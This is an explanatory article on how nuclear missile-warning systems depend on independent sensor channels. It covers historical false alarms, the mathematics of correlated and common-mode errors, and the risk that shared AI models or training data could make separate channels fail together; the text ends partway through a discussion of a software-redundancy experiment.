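# Correlated errors from shared AI models and training data in nuclear missile warning

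## How does missile warning use redundancy, and what has to be independent?

A missile-warning system is the network of satellites, radars, computers and duty officers that warns a government that ballistic missiles may be flying towards its territory. The United States and Russia run the largest ones. A mistaken report of attack could start a nuclear war, and a real attack would leave leaders only minutes to respond, so both countries developed procedures that seek further evidence before anyone acts on a first report. Engineers call this redundancy, and it protects against a false report only if the sources do not make the same mistake at the same time.

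*Correlated errors* are mistakes that coincide more often than chance would produce. In a warning system, they can come from a shared computer, a shared communication line or an assumption that all the staff hold. Machine learning adds another possible cause, because two sources could misread an event in the same way if their software was developed from the same trained model or the same training data. No public record shows that the sources in any nuclear warning system share an AI model today. The concern is based on modernisation plans and evidence from other fields, and judging it requires knowing where a warning system depends on its sources being separate.

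### From sensor to president

Much of what the public knows about the American missile warning sequence comes from a Senate inquiry. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how sensors detect a launch, computers and links carry the data, and officers at command posts decide what the data mean.

Infrared satellites first detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and the system compares that signature with signatures from earlier Soviet missiles. Ground radars detect the missile a few minutes later, once it has climbed into their field of view, by picking up radio waves that bounce off it. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, put the first detection about two minutes after launch and the radar confirmation between five and a half and nine and a half minutes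 after it.

Each site assesses its own data before anyone combines them. In Marsh's account, the signal goes to a ground station, where a computer analyses it and shows the result to an operator. The computer then sends a message to the command posts, which check that the site really sent it. The sensor, software, link, site and analyst together make up one *warning channel*.

In the 1980s the messages went to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command whose command post was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Staff there telephoned the sensor sites. Staff at one desk compared the detection with a catalogue of more than 4,000 objects in space, those at another reported solar activity, and those at a third added any relevant intelligence. NORAD's commander then judged whether North America was under threat. If the threat still seemed real, senior officers and finally the president would be told.

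Three other command posts followed events alongside NORAD: Strategic Air Command (which ran the bombers and land-based missiles), the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the Pentagon centre's alternate. These posts were only partly independent of NORAD. Hart and Goldwater report that the satellites and the coastal radars for submarine-launched missiles fed all four posts directly, while every other radar fed only NORAD, which passed on its results. An officer in the Pentagon could therefore compare two computations for a submarine attack, but had only NORAD's for the radar tracks of intercontinental missiles.

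### The three conferences and what the counts measure

An ambiguous or threatening detection set off a series of conference calls. The duty officers of the four posts first held a Missile Display Conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started precautions like preparing bombers for takeoff. A Missile Attack Conference would add the president, but none is known to have taken place.

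Marsh obtained the yearly numbers from NORAD:

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Each year, 43 to 255 conferences dealt with a possible threat, and either none or two of them went further. Marsh attributes the rise in the number of conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for convening a conference.

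Some sources give much larger totals. *Let's go No-LOW*, an article on launch-on-warning policy, repeats a Center for Defense Information figure of 20,784 false indications of missile attack from 1977 through 1984, with more than 5 per cent serious enough for a second look. That figure appears to be the number of routine conferences. Marsh's routine conferences add up to 17,796 for 1977 to 1983, which leaves about 3,000 for 1984, in line with the preceding years. The 999 possible-threat conferences equal 5.6 per cent of the routine ones. Few of the routine conferences should be called false indications of attack. Hart and Goldwater trace all 3,703 of those held between January 1979 and June 1980 either to a real physical phenomenon detected by a sensor or to a change in the sensors' configuration. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD went through the same routine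 whenever it responded to a foreign missile launch.

Marsh treats all six Threat Assessment Conferences as false alarms in which the sensor sites had no launch on their displays. Hart and Goldwater's list for 1979 and 1980 contradicts this. Two of the four conferences began with faults inside the computer and communication equipment, but one began when a radar tracked a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and another when the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine in a training exercise. Odom (1980) explains in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a White House memorandum from the following day, that the launch caused alarm because the projected "fan" of one missile's possible tracks included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The counts therefore record how often officers conferred, which is a poor measure of how often a sensor was wrong, and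 they do not show how often two sensors were wrong together.

### Two sensors, or any two of three sources

*Dual phenomenology* is the requirement that two sensors relying on different physical effects, usually infrared and radar, both indicate an attack. Hart and Goldwater call it a "fundamental and critical design feature". Whatever fools one sensor should not fool the other. Sunlight reflecting off the Earth can resemble a rocket plume in the infrared, but it gives a radar nothing to track. A radar can track a dead rocket body, but the body has no burning motor for an infrared satellite to detect.

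A second sensor is also useful when it detects nothing. Forden, Podvig and Postol argue in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that the most important service of the American warning satellites up to then had been to assure policymakers that nobody had launched anything. That assurance is justified only if the sensor is working and would have detected a real missile.

In Marsh's account, NORAD's commander reported "high confidence" to the president only when more than one family of sensors confirmed the threat. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command and control, described a looser rule in which NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two of the three justified high confidence. The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's mathematical model of false alarms, *Analyzing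 and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), quotes Blair's description.

The difference matters most in a crisis, when strategic intelligence, which is a judgement about whether the adversary is likely to attack, can stay alarming for days. During that time one of Blair's three sources is already positive, so in practice a single sensor is enough to satisfy a rule that requires any two. Blair also reported that NORAD worried about sabotage and jamming, and so counted an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a positive indication. Taken literally, the two rules mean that a high-confidence assessment could have rested on alarming intelligence and an unexplained radar outage, without any sensor having detected a missile. Nothing in the public record shows that this ever happened.

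A state's launch posture determines how much evidence it needs before it may launch its own missiles. As Marsh and Barrett and colleagues use the terms, *launch on warning* permits a launch before impact on evidence from one family of sensors, while *launch under attack* requires evidence from two. Usage varies. *Let's go No-LOW* equates the Pentagon's "launch under attack" with launch on warning, and adds that Russian experts commonly take it to mean a response after nuclear detonations. Marsh wrote that the United States had a launch-under-attack policy but no launch-on-warning policy. Barrett and colleagues assume in their model that the United States and Russia both move from launch under attack to launch on warning when tension is high, but they acknowledge that analysts dispute whether and when either country has used these postures.

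Waiting for the second sensor leaves less time to decide. Under Marsh's assumptions, a president who waits has 17 to 21 minutes to decide about an intercontinental missile with a 30-minute flight. For a missile launched from a submarine close to the coast, waiting leaves three minutes at best and possibly none, which explains the pressure to act on one sensor.

### What independence means

A *false alarm* is a report of an attack that is not happening, such as when the satellite channel classifies a solar reflection as a launch. A *miss* is a failure to report a real attack, such as when the radar channel classifies a warhead as debris. Designers cannot eliminate both. Hart and Goldwater call the balance a continuing problem, since a sensor that must detect every launch will also react to many other things. Requiring two sensors to agree shifts the balance toward misses, because a miss by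 either one prevents confirmation of a real attack.

*Independence* is a statement about errors, given the true state of the world. Two channels should agree when missiles are in the air, and such agreement is no defect. The condition is that once we fix whether an attack is really happening, an error in one channel leaves the chance of an error in the other unchanged:

P(both err | state) = P(first errs | state) × P(second errs | state)

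where "state" is either attack or no attack. Suppose that nobody has launched anything, and that in any given hour each channel has one chance in a thousand of a false alarm. If the channels are independent, a double false alarm has one chance in a million. If a single cause sets off both, the chance may be close to one in a thousand, and the second channel has added almost nothing.

Marsh's estimate depends on this condition. She assumed one false alarm a year across the two sensor families and calculated that a second would begin within 27 minutes of the first, soon enough for the two to overlap while there was still time to launch, about once in 19,500 years. The worst case would be once a year if a single sensor were enough. She treated the alarms as unrelated random arrivals, so her estimate does not cover an event that triggers both.

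In a *common-mode failure*, one shared cause makes several supposedly separate channels fail. In November 1979, for example, test data entered NORAD's computer system and appeared there as a mass raid.

Machine learning adds three things that channels could share. *Training data* are the examples from which a model derives its patterns. For a plume classifier, they might be recordings of rocket launches, forest fires and sunlit clouds. If one type of cloud is missing, the classifier may not reliably distinguish it from a launch. The library of Soviet infrared signatures served a similar purpose in 1980. A *foundation model* is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. One contractor might adapt it to satellite images and another to radar returns, and both products could inherit the same blind spot. *Learned fusion* uses a trained model, instead of fixed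 rules or separate judgements, to combine data from several sensors. It might turn satellite and radar data into a single threat score. None of these machine-learning examples describes a system known to be in service.

Dual phenomenology ensures that the two reports come from sensors that use different physics. A warning system that counts those reports as two pieces of evidence also relies on at least five other kinds of independence.

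| Separation | The shared cause it guards against | Example from missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | A natural event that resembles a missile to every sensor | Heat from the motor; radar echo from the body |
| Software | One bug or one badly set threshold | Direct sensor display beside NORAD's computed display |
| Data | The same gap or wrong label in every reference set | Plume signatures for satellites; catalogue of orbiting objects for radar tracks |
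| Site | Fire, power loss or sabotage in one place | Sensor stations and command posts far apart |
| Supplier | A defect that one manufacturer builds into everything it sells | Different makers for satellite and radar processing |
| People | One expectation that colours every judgement | Site operators assess their data before NORAD does |

A warning system can have one kind of separation without another. For example, two sensors can rely on different physics but send their data through the same computer. Supplier separation was incomplete in 1980, at least inside NORAD. Honeywell's machines processed NORAD's messages, and Honeywell audited the configuration of its own equipment there after that year's false alerts. On the human side, Hart and Goldwater wanted the officers who determine whether an attack is under way to remain separate from those who respond to it.

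### What is known of the present systems

The conference ladder, the counts, the timings and Blair's rule describe the Cold War system. The best public source on later American procedure is a 2011 Strategic Command instruction, which the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, finds that dual phenomenology is still used to determine the threat level and that the conferences are now called National Event and National Threat. Hayes cautions that a newer instruction may have replaced this one.

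The 2011 document also distinguishes two kinds of warning. Warning of an attack on North America has to be unambiguous, while warning for forces in a regional theatre puts speed first and accepts more false reports. The same sensor message travels to the correlation centre over a fast link and a slower, hardier one, and software there deletes the second copy. Using two links makes the message more likely to arrive but doesn't provide independent evidence, because both carry the same observation. If the centre failed to delete the copy, it might count that observation twice.

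American missile warning still uses satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System for the first phase of flight and ground radars for the middle phase, within a command network of more than 250 components (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, state that an American alert requires detection by at least two different and independent sensor systems. They also expect AI to fuse the sensor data, but say this is an assumption because the details are secret.

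Less is documented about the Russian system. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the Soviet chain largely from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The satellite centre reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which reported to the Air Defence Forces, which reported to the General Staff. The country's leaders could then issue a preliminary command, which made the launch network physically able to carry a launch order but did not itself order a launch. After that, the General Staff would normally wait for nuclear detonations on Soviet soil. Barrett and colleagues treat the Russian system as functionally equivalent to the American one. That is hard to reconcile with Podvig's account, because a procedure that waits for detonations depends far less on whether satellites and radars err independently.

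How far that reassurance still applies is uncertain. Russia's published 2020 doctrine allows nuclear use on "reliable data" about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of air and space weapons. Podvig reads the wording as an explicit option to launch on warning data alone, possibly included to keep adversaries guessing. He infers that the basic procedure is still the Soviet one because he sees strategic conditions as unchanged.

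## Have shared faults defeated separate warning channels before?

Shared faults have put a false attack on the screens of several command posts at once, most convincingly in November 1979. But no well-documented false alarm involved both infrared satellites and radars reporting a nonexistent attack. Staff usually found the error by comparing the warning with data the fault had not affected, such as direct sensor readings.

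In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a study for the RAND research institute, Barrett (2016) identifies two kinds of false alarm that dual phenomenology does not stop. One comes from a fault in the equipment that handles data after it leaves the sensors, and the other from a real event that looks like a launch to both satellites and radars. Dual phenomenology does screen out a third kind, caused by errors in a single sensor. The main cases fall into these three groups.

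| Event | Source of the alarm | What exposed it | Time until staff judged it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | One radar: echo from the moon | No predicted impacts | Not recorded |
| 9 November 1979 | Shared computer: test data | Direct sensor data | Under six minutes, or eight |
| 5 March 1980 | One radar's computer: simulated target | Staff knew of the test | Almost at once |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Shared communications equipment: faulty chip | Direct sensor data; conflicting displays | Minutes |
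| 26 September 1983 | Satellite software: difficult light | An officer's check of the satellite picture | Not recorded |
| 25 January 1995 | Real research rocket | Unclear | Disputed |

### Errors inside one channel

The radar station at Thule in Greenland had been in service for only a few days when the moon rose into its beams on 5 October 1960. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an Air Force history of the radar network, the echo set off a level-five alarm at NORAD, the highest level at the time. The radar swept two fans of radio waves across the sky, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. The moon took 20 minutes to pass from the lower fan to the upper, which was too slow for a missile, since planners expected a missile's whole flight to last 33 to 46 minutes. The computer also predicted no impacts, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. They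 had no infrared warning satellite to consult and relied on the radar's own data.

In 1957, the Air Force required designers to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray's summary of the requirement does not mention the moon. *The Moonrise Problem*, an essay on AI safety, infers from this omission that engineers who leave a real phenomenon out of a specification will probably leave it out of artificial training data too.

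Soon afterwards, orbiting satellites and their fragments set off alarms at Thule and at a second station in Clear, Alaska. The stations were far apart, but they used the same type of search radar and had the same prime contractor. Engineers had to modify both stations in July 1961. Ray does not report that the two ever raised an alarm about the same object at the same time, but the distance between them did not protect against an oversight in their shared design.

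A single radar could also give a false warning. On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the American west coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon (Odom (1979), *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*). Two days later the cause was still unknown. Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, told the White House that a falling Soviet space object had come to look less likely, partly because the software should have distinguished such objects from missiles. A year later, Hart and Goldwater nevertheless attributed the warning to a falling rocket body.

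On 5 March 1980 engineers were testing PAVE PAWS West, a new radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles. The first two simulations ran correctly, but during the third the radar's computer identified one simulated target as real and sent it to NORAD, which convened a display conference within about a minute. Staff recognised the error immediately because the radar was not yet in service and a NORAD general was watching the test. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes this case and another from the following day, when a wrongly set switch at a satellite ground station in Australia sent out test data as real. Everyone involved in the satellite test had received 72 hours' notice and was on an open telephone line. In its draft, the Joint Staff blamed the operator in Australia, but an accompanying Pentagon memorandum attributed the error to the order that operator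 received.

Both March errors started at the sensor end, so a second sensor could have contradicted them. Staff didn't need one because they already knew a test was in progress.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 also began in one channel. In Podvig's account, a computer algorithm reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The alarm passed automatically to the next command post and apparently reached the General Staff. The crew checked its equipment and software and found no malfunction. But the satellites' visual picture did not confirm a launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. He also reasoned that a real American attack would involve more than a handful of missiles, and that the satellite system, formally in service for less than a year, was unproven. A commission reportedly found that the software had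 mishandled the signal in difficult light.

Petrov's visual check relied on the same satellites and the same physics as the algorithm, but a person looked at a picture that the algorithm had misread. The check would have been much weaker if Petrov had seen only the algorithm's conclusion. Podvig considers the popular account of a narrowly averted war exaggerated, because higher command posts would probably have rejected the alarm anyway and Soviet procedure did not call for an immediate launch.

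### Real launches that resemble an attack

On 25 January 1995 Norway launched a Black Brant XII research rocket towards the North Pole. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres in view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula, and by all indications the warning system raised an alarm. Much of the rest is disputed. President Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear command terminal to confer with military leaders. Podvig doubts this because no disinterested source with knowledge of the matter confirmed that anyone activated the terminals, and some evidence suggests that officials only showed Yeltsin the terminal the following day.

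Russian radar correctly detected a rocket in flight, but Barrett writes that the rocket apparently resembled a submarine-launched missile on the radar. A suitably placed infrared satellite might have detected the burning motor. This second sensor would then have confirmed the launch and made the mistaken interpretation of an attack seem more credible. The best evidence against an attack was Norway's advance notice, which most likely never reached the radar operators. Norway later changed its notification procedures.

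The Soviet submarine launches of March 1980 posed a similar problem for NORAD. Odom reported that officers ended their conference after five minutes, once they had determined that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. They resolved the ambiguity by observing more of the missiles' flight path, which takes time that a government under real attack would not have.

Barrett expects more cases of this kind as more countries acquire ballistic missiles. An American strike using long-range missiles with conventional warheads could also cause one, because Russian satellites and radars could both mistake it for a nuclear attack. These cases matter a great deal for shared AI models because every channel could misread the same real event at the same time.

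### Faults behind the sensors

NORAD used to check its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending a filler message. The filler had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In June 1980 a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began to replace some of the zeros with twos at random, so different posts received different numbers.

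*3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), written for NORAD, describes a small false warning on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command and the alternate Pentagon post displayed missiles while NORAD and the main Pentagon centre displayed none. A larger one followed on 3 June. At about 2:26 in the morning, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. When the command telephoned NORAD, staff there had no sign of a launch and no display of what their own equipment was sending out.

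Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers rejected the warning within minutes. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. The direct feeds from the sensors bypassed the faulty chip. On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false numbers returned, and bomber crews started their engines again.

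The alarm of 9 November 1979 was more convincing. According to the U.S. Space Force, NORAD was testing new warning software with a simulated world war, which included hundreds of artificial launch messages and was supposed to run on an off-line backup system. The simulation somehow reached the live display. Barrett and many others say someone played a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive, in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), calls that story a distortion and says the alarm came from software already running to test NORAD's computers. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of investigation that engineers could not replicate the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

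In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded a memorandum for President Carter in which Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, described the effects of the false warning. NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

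Within 60 seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies, because they also received data directly from sensors. The satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no missiles, and both were working normally. According to Brown, a firm judgement came less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment.

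The random errors of June 1980 were recognizable as errors because the command posts' displays disagreed. In 1979, the posts had all received the same coherent scenario. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the warning did not look like a local glitch because it appeared in more than one place. That agreement gave no evidence of a real attack, since all the displays had the same source.

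### Why 1979 is the closest precedent for shared training data

A simulated attack reflects what its writers expect an attack to look like. Developers of an AI model for missile warning would have to rely on simulations, because nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack. If several contractors trained their models on the same simulations, the models could learn the same mistaken picture of an attack. Separate warning channels could then make the same error, and their agreement would look like confirmation. In 1979, one simulated attack had much the same effect on several command posts at once.

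The 1979 false alarm is an imperfect comparison because the test scenario appeared on the screens without any sensor input, whereas a trained model normally needs something to misread. Little in an empty sky would look like a missile to both an infrared satellite and a radar, so shared training is more likely to cause a joint false alarm when something real is in flight, such as an unfamiliar rocket. A fault from shared training would also be harder to remove than the test scenario, which staff could take off the live system. The influence of bad training examples would remain in every copy of a model until somebody found it and retrained them all.

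Direct contact with the sensor sites exposed the 1979 error because the test data had entered further down the chain and never reached the sites. Their operators could therefore independently confirm that their screens showed no attack. The other command posts' software was also partly separate. Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, described these posts as using different hardware and software from NORAD's.

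If the satellite station, the radar site and NORAD had all used the same trained model to classify what they detected, a call to the site during an ambiguous launch could have returned NORAD's own mistake. During a real attack, the model might have failed to recognise the missiles at all three, and the site would have reported no missiles, the same kind of report that reassured officers in 1979. A site operator who examined the raw data, as Petrov did, would still have provided a partly independent check.

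Even with separate software, the check could have failed. Wright notes that the situation would have been far more serious if communications had been down or the radars had happened to detect unrelated missile launches.

Warning systems treated artificial data as real in five known cases between January 1978 and March 1980, though the errors arose in different ways. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site ran its combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. The computer reported a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff before the early-warning army called it off, about seven minutes before the projected impact. In March 1979 another Soviet computer processed a calibration trajectory as a real American missile. The other three cases were the November 1979 alarm and two American test errors in March 1980.

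### What the investigators changed

Brown told Carter that a new rule against connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. Test data passed as real on two consecutive days four months later, though by other routes. The stronger remedy was physical separation. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the November alarm, and the request had failed for lack of funds. Afterwards the Air Force spent $16 million on a test facility in Colorado Springs, electrically and physically separate from Cheyenne Mountain and equivalent in function to the live system. GAO, in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), reported that testing no longer took place on the live computers and concluded that this type of false alert should not recur. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits federal programmes for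 Congress.)

After June 1980 NORAD changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. Engineers added programs to check that each outgoing message matched its input data, and a display that showed NORAD's staff what they were sending. NORAD's commander now had to release every warning message. Strategic Air Command's duty officer, who had previously alerted the bombers on any indication of attack, now had to compare NORAD's warning with direct sensor data under most conditions. Only this last change made officers consult a second source of evidence before they acted, while the others made the shared equipment less likely to fail.

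NORAD was less sure of the cause than the public explanation suggested. Brown told Carter in July 1980 that engineers had not been able to make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and warned that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert.

Five years later Bowsher, who headed GAO, told Congress that NORAD had addressed the deficiencies behind the 1979 and 1980 failures but that "false events have not stopped". His public testimony doesn't include their number or causes. He also said it was a problem that NORAD's computers and those at the other three posts processed data differently, so the same input could lead to different assessments. The Air Force had recognised this in 1980 and had removed about half of the differences by 1985. Contradictory displays are a serious burden when leaders have only minutes, but removing each difference also removes a chance to notice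 that one program is wrong.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

The known cases are the ones that somebody noticed, recorded and eventually released. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false messages from its computers and communications equipment, though its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that these might occur two or three times a year. The alarm of 28 May 1980 became public only in 2012, and the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) added new information on the alarms of 1977 to 1980. There are almost no documents on Soviet accidents, although Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

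Counting the cases would mislead in other ways. One chip produced both June alarms, so they count as a single piece of evidence about how often equipment fails. The American cases of 1979 and 1980 also cluster around a new computer system that NORAD introduced in 1979 and was still testing, so a rate from those years is a poor guide to the decades before or after.

No known false alarm has appeared in both satellites and radars, which is mildly reassuring, but nobody outside the warning system knows how many events could have caused such an alarm. The history contains no evidence about whether warning systems would miss a real attack, because no country has ever launched one with nuclear missiles.

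## How much protection is lost when errors are correlated?

No known false alarm has appeared in both satellites and radars, so analysts have to calculate the probability of a joint error instead of taking it from the historical record. If the two channels err independently, that probability is the product of their individual false alarm probabilities. This product is so small that even an uncommon shared cause can account for most joint errors, and leaving that cause out can make the estimate too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

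### Two channels that err equally often

Let p be the chance that a channel raises a false alarm in a given hour when nobody has launched anything, and suppose that it is the same for both channels. The correlation r measures how far their errors coincide. It is 0 if the channels are independent and 1 if they always err together. Statisticians take the excess of joint errors over the independent rate, p², and divide it by the largest excess possible:

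r = (P(both err) − p²) / (p − p²)

Rearranging gives the joint error rate:

P(both err) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

In an invented example, two systems each have an error probability p of 1 in 1,000, and the correlation r between their errors is 0.01. If their errors were independent, both would err together one time in a million. The correlation adds about ten in a million, so joint errors are about 11 times as common as they would be under independence.

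A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice. When one of these channels errs, the other errs too about 1.1 per cent of the time, instead of the 0.1 per cent expected if their errors were independent. An engineer who reviewed a hundred false alarms from one channel would expect to find about one that the other shared, and might well find none.

The second term exceeds the first once r is greater than roughly p, so the more reliable the channels are, the less correlation it takes to make the calculation inaccurate. For channels that err once in 1,000 hours, independence is a fair approximation only if r is well below 0.001.

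### Alarms that overlap by chance

Real alarms last for some minutes, so two of them can coincide without starting together. Behind the estimate by Marsh of one double alarm in about 19,500 years is a Poisson process, in which alarms arrive at random at a constant average rate. The chance that the next alarm begins within k minutes of the last one is then

P(next alarm within k minutes) = 1 − e^(−λk) ≈ λk

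where λ is the number of alarms per minute. With one alarm a year and a window of 27 minutes, this comes to 0.000051. For a submarine-launched missile Marsh used a window of 9 minutes, which lengthens the wait to about 58,400 years. She regarded both waiting times as minimums, partly because her single combined rate also counts two alarms from the same family of sensors, which would not satisfy dual phenomenology.

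These figures are minimums only if the two systems' alarms never share a cause, because Marsh assumed that the alarms were independent. If, for illustration, one alarm in 100 came from an event that triggered both systems, a double alarm would occur about once a century. A shared cause behind one alarm in 19,500 would double her rate of double alarms.

Marsh also required the two sensors to agree roughly on where the missile came from and where it would land. Two unrelated false alarms would seldom agree on both, so this requirement makes a dangerous coincidence even rarer. But a shared cause could easily produce matching reports, as the test scenario did on several command posts' displays in November 1979.

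A more general version of the calculation allows each channel its own alarm rate. An alarm in one channel overlaps an alarm in the other if it starts up to one alarm's length before or after it, so

overlaps per year = 2 × a × b × d

where a and b are the yearly numbers of alarms and d is the length of an alarm as a fraction of a year. Take an invented rate of 100 alarms a year in each channel, and a length of 3.5 minutes, the most likely time to resolve an alarm in the model by Barrett and colleagues. The alarms overlap 0.13 times a year, or about once in seven and a half years. If one alarm in 100 has a shared cause, that adds one double alarm every year, and the total rises more than eightfold.

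Overlaps from a shared cause also last longer. If every alarm lasts exactly 3.5 minutes, two that coincide by chance overlap for 1.75 minutes on average, while two that start together overlap for the full 3.5. Marsh assumed that a president would need at least three minutes of overlap to carry out a launch. An overlap that long would happen by chance about once in 53 years, but the shared cause would produce one every year.

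### Alarms that outlast the time to decide

Other models of accidental nuclear war do not really model overlap. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) considered a crisis in which both superpowers had adopted launch on warning, so that one severe alarm could be enough to start a war. They concluded from NORAD's data that such an alarm would occur about 50 per cent of the time during a lengthy crisis.

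Barrett and colleagues adapted this approach. In their model, a false alarm becomes dangerous in a crisis if staff have not resolved it when the time to decide runs out. If the time needed to resolve an alarm is exponentially distributed with mean y, and leaders have w minutes, then

P(alarm still unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

Under launch on warning, the estimated time an American president has before the deadline is most likely 20.25 minutes for an intercontinental missile and 3.25 minutes for a submarine-launched one. If alarms take a mean of 3.5 minutes to resolve, about 0.3 per cent of intercontinental missile alarms and 40 per cent of submarine-launched missile alarms would still be unresolved at the deadline.

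Barrett and colleagues assume that mistaken indications of attack are independent random events with constant rates, and that the model's other variables are mostly uncorrelated. For the more serious alarms, which a second sensor would normally have confirmed, they used the historical number of Threat Assessment Conferences instead of calculating how often false alarms on two channels would coincide. Their figures therefore include the effects of any shared causes present between 1977 and 1983, but not of causes introduced by newer technology. The number of conferences is also a weak proxy for two-sensor alarms, given what triggered those in 1979 and 1980.

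Their 90 per cent interval for the yearly probability of inadvertent nuclear war runs from 0.0002 to 0.07. The interval is wide, but it still leaves out the uncertainty about new shared causes.

Correlation could also affect how long alarms take to resolve. NORAD's staff resolved past alarms quickly because other data contradicted them. If a second channel repeated the error, the alarm would probably take longer to resolve. Doubling the mean resolution time from 3.5 to 7 minutes, again as an illustration, would raise the share of intercontinental alarms still open at the deadline eighteenfold, from 0.3 to 5.5 per cent, even with the same number of alarms.

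### The beta factor

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors face a similar problem with backup equipment. Their simplest tool, the *beta-factor model*, divides each component's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from causes that disable all the redundant components together, and the rest comes from causes that affect one component alone. For two components that each fail with probability p,

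P(both fail) = βp + (1 − β)² × p²

When p is small, β has almost the same effect as r. With p at 1 in 1,000 and β at 0.01, joint failures are again about 11 times as common as they would be if errors were independent. But β is easier to picture, because it is the share of one channel's errors that the other channel would also make.

*Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.0138 as the alpha factor that the nuclear power industry currently uses for a pair of emergency diesel generators. This means that both generators fail in 1.38 per cent of all failure events, which implies that about 2.7 per cent of each generator's own failures are shared. Two warning channels with the same share and an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would err together about 28 times as often as independent channels. Whether warning channels resemble diesel generators in this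 respect is unknown.

Bui and colleagues criticize such figures because the records of joint failures are sparse and open to interpretation, contain little information about causes, and are slow to reflect digital upgrades. New designs may have no records at all. The database in their case study held 52 generator failures, which at the industry's rate should include less than one joint failure. When they simulated fatigue in one coupling of the generators' oil system, imperfect repair contributed far more to the uncertainty about joint failure than the physics of the metal did. In software, the nearest equivalent to imperfect repair might be a faulty update that one contractor sends to every channel.

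### Twenty-seven programs for one radar problem

A beta factor describes a cause that affects several components at once, such as bad maintenance. Programs can also fail together even when the people who wrote them have never communicated.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification and the system uses the answer most versions give. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the method was rare because of its cost, but people have lately started trying it again because language models produce code cheaply.

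The task came from an aerospace company and is close to missile warning. Each program read simulated radar echoes, decided whether they came from a threatening object and, if so, signalled the launch of an interceptor. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Every version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

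Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99 per cent of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times in the million tests. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

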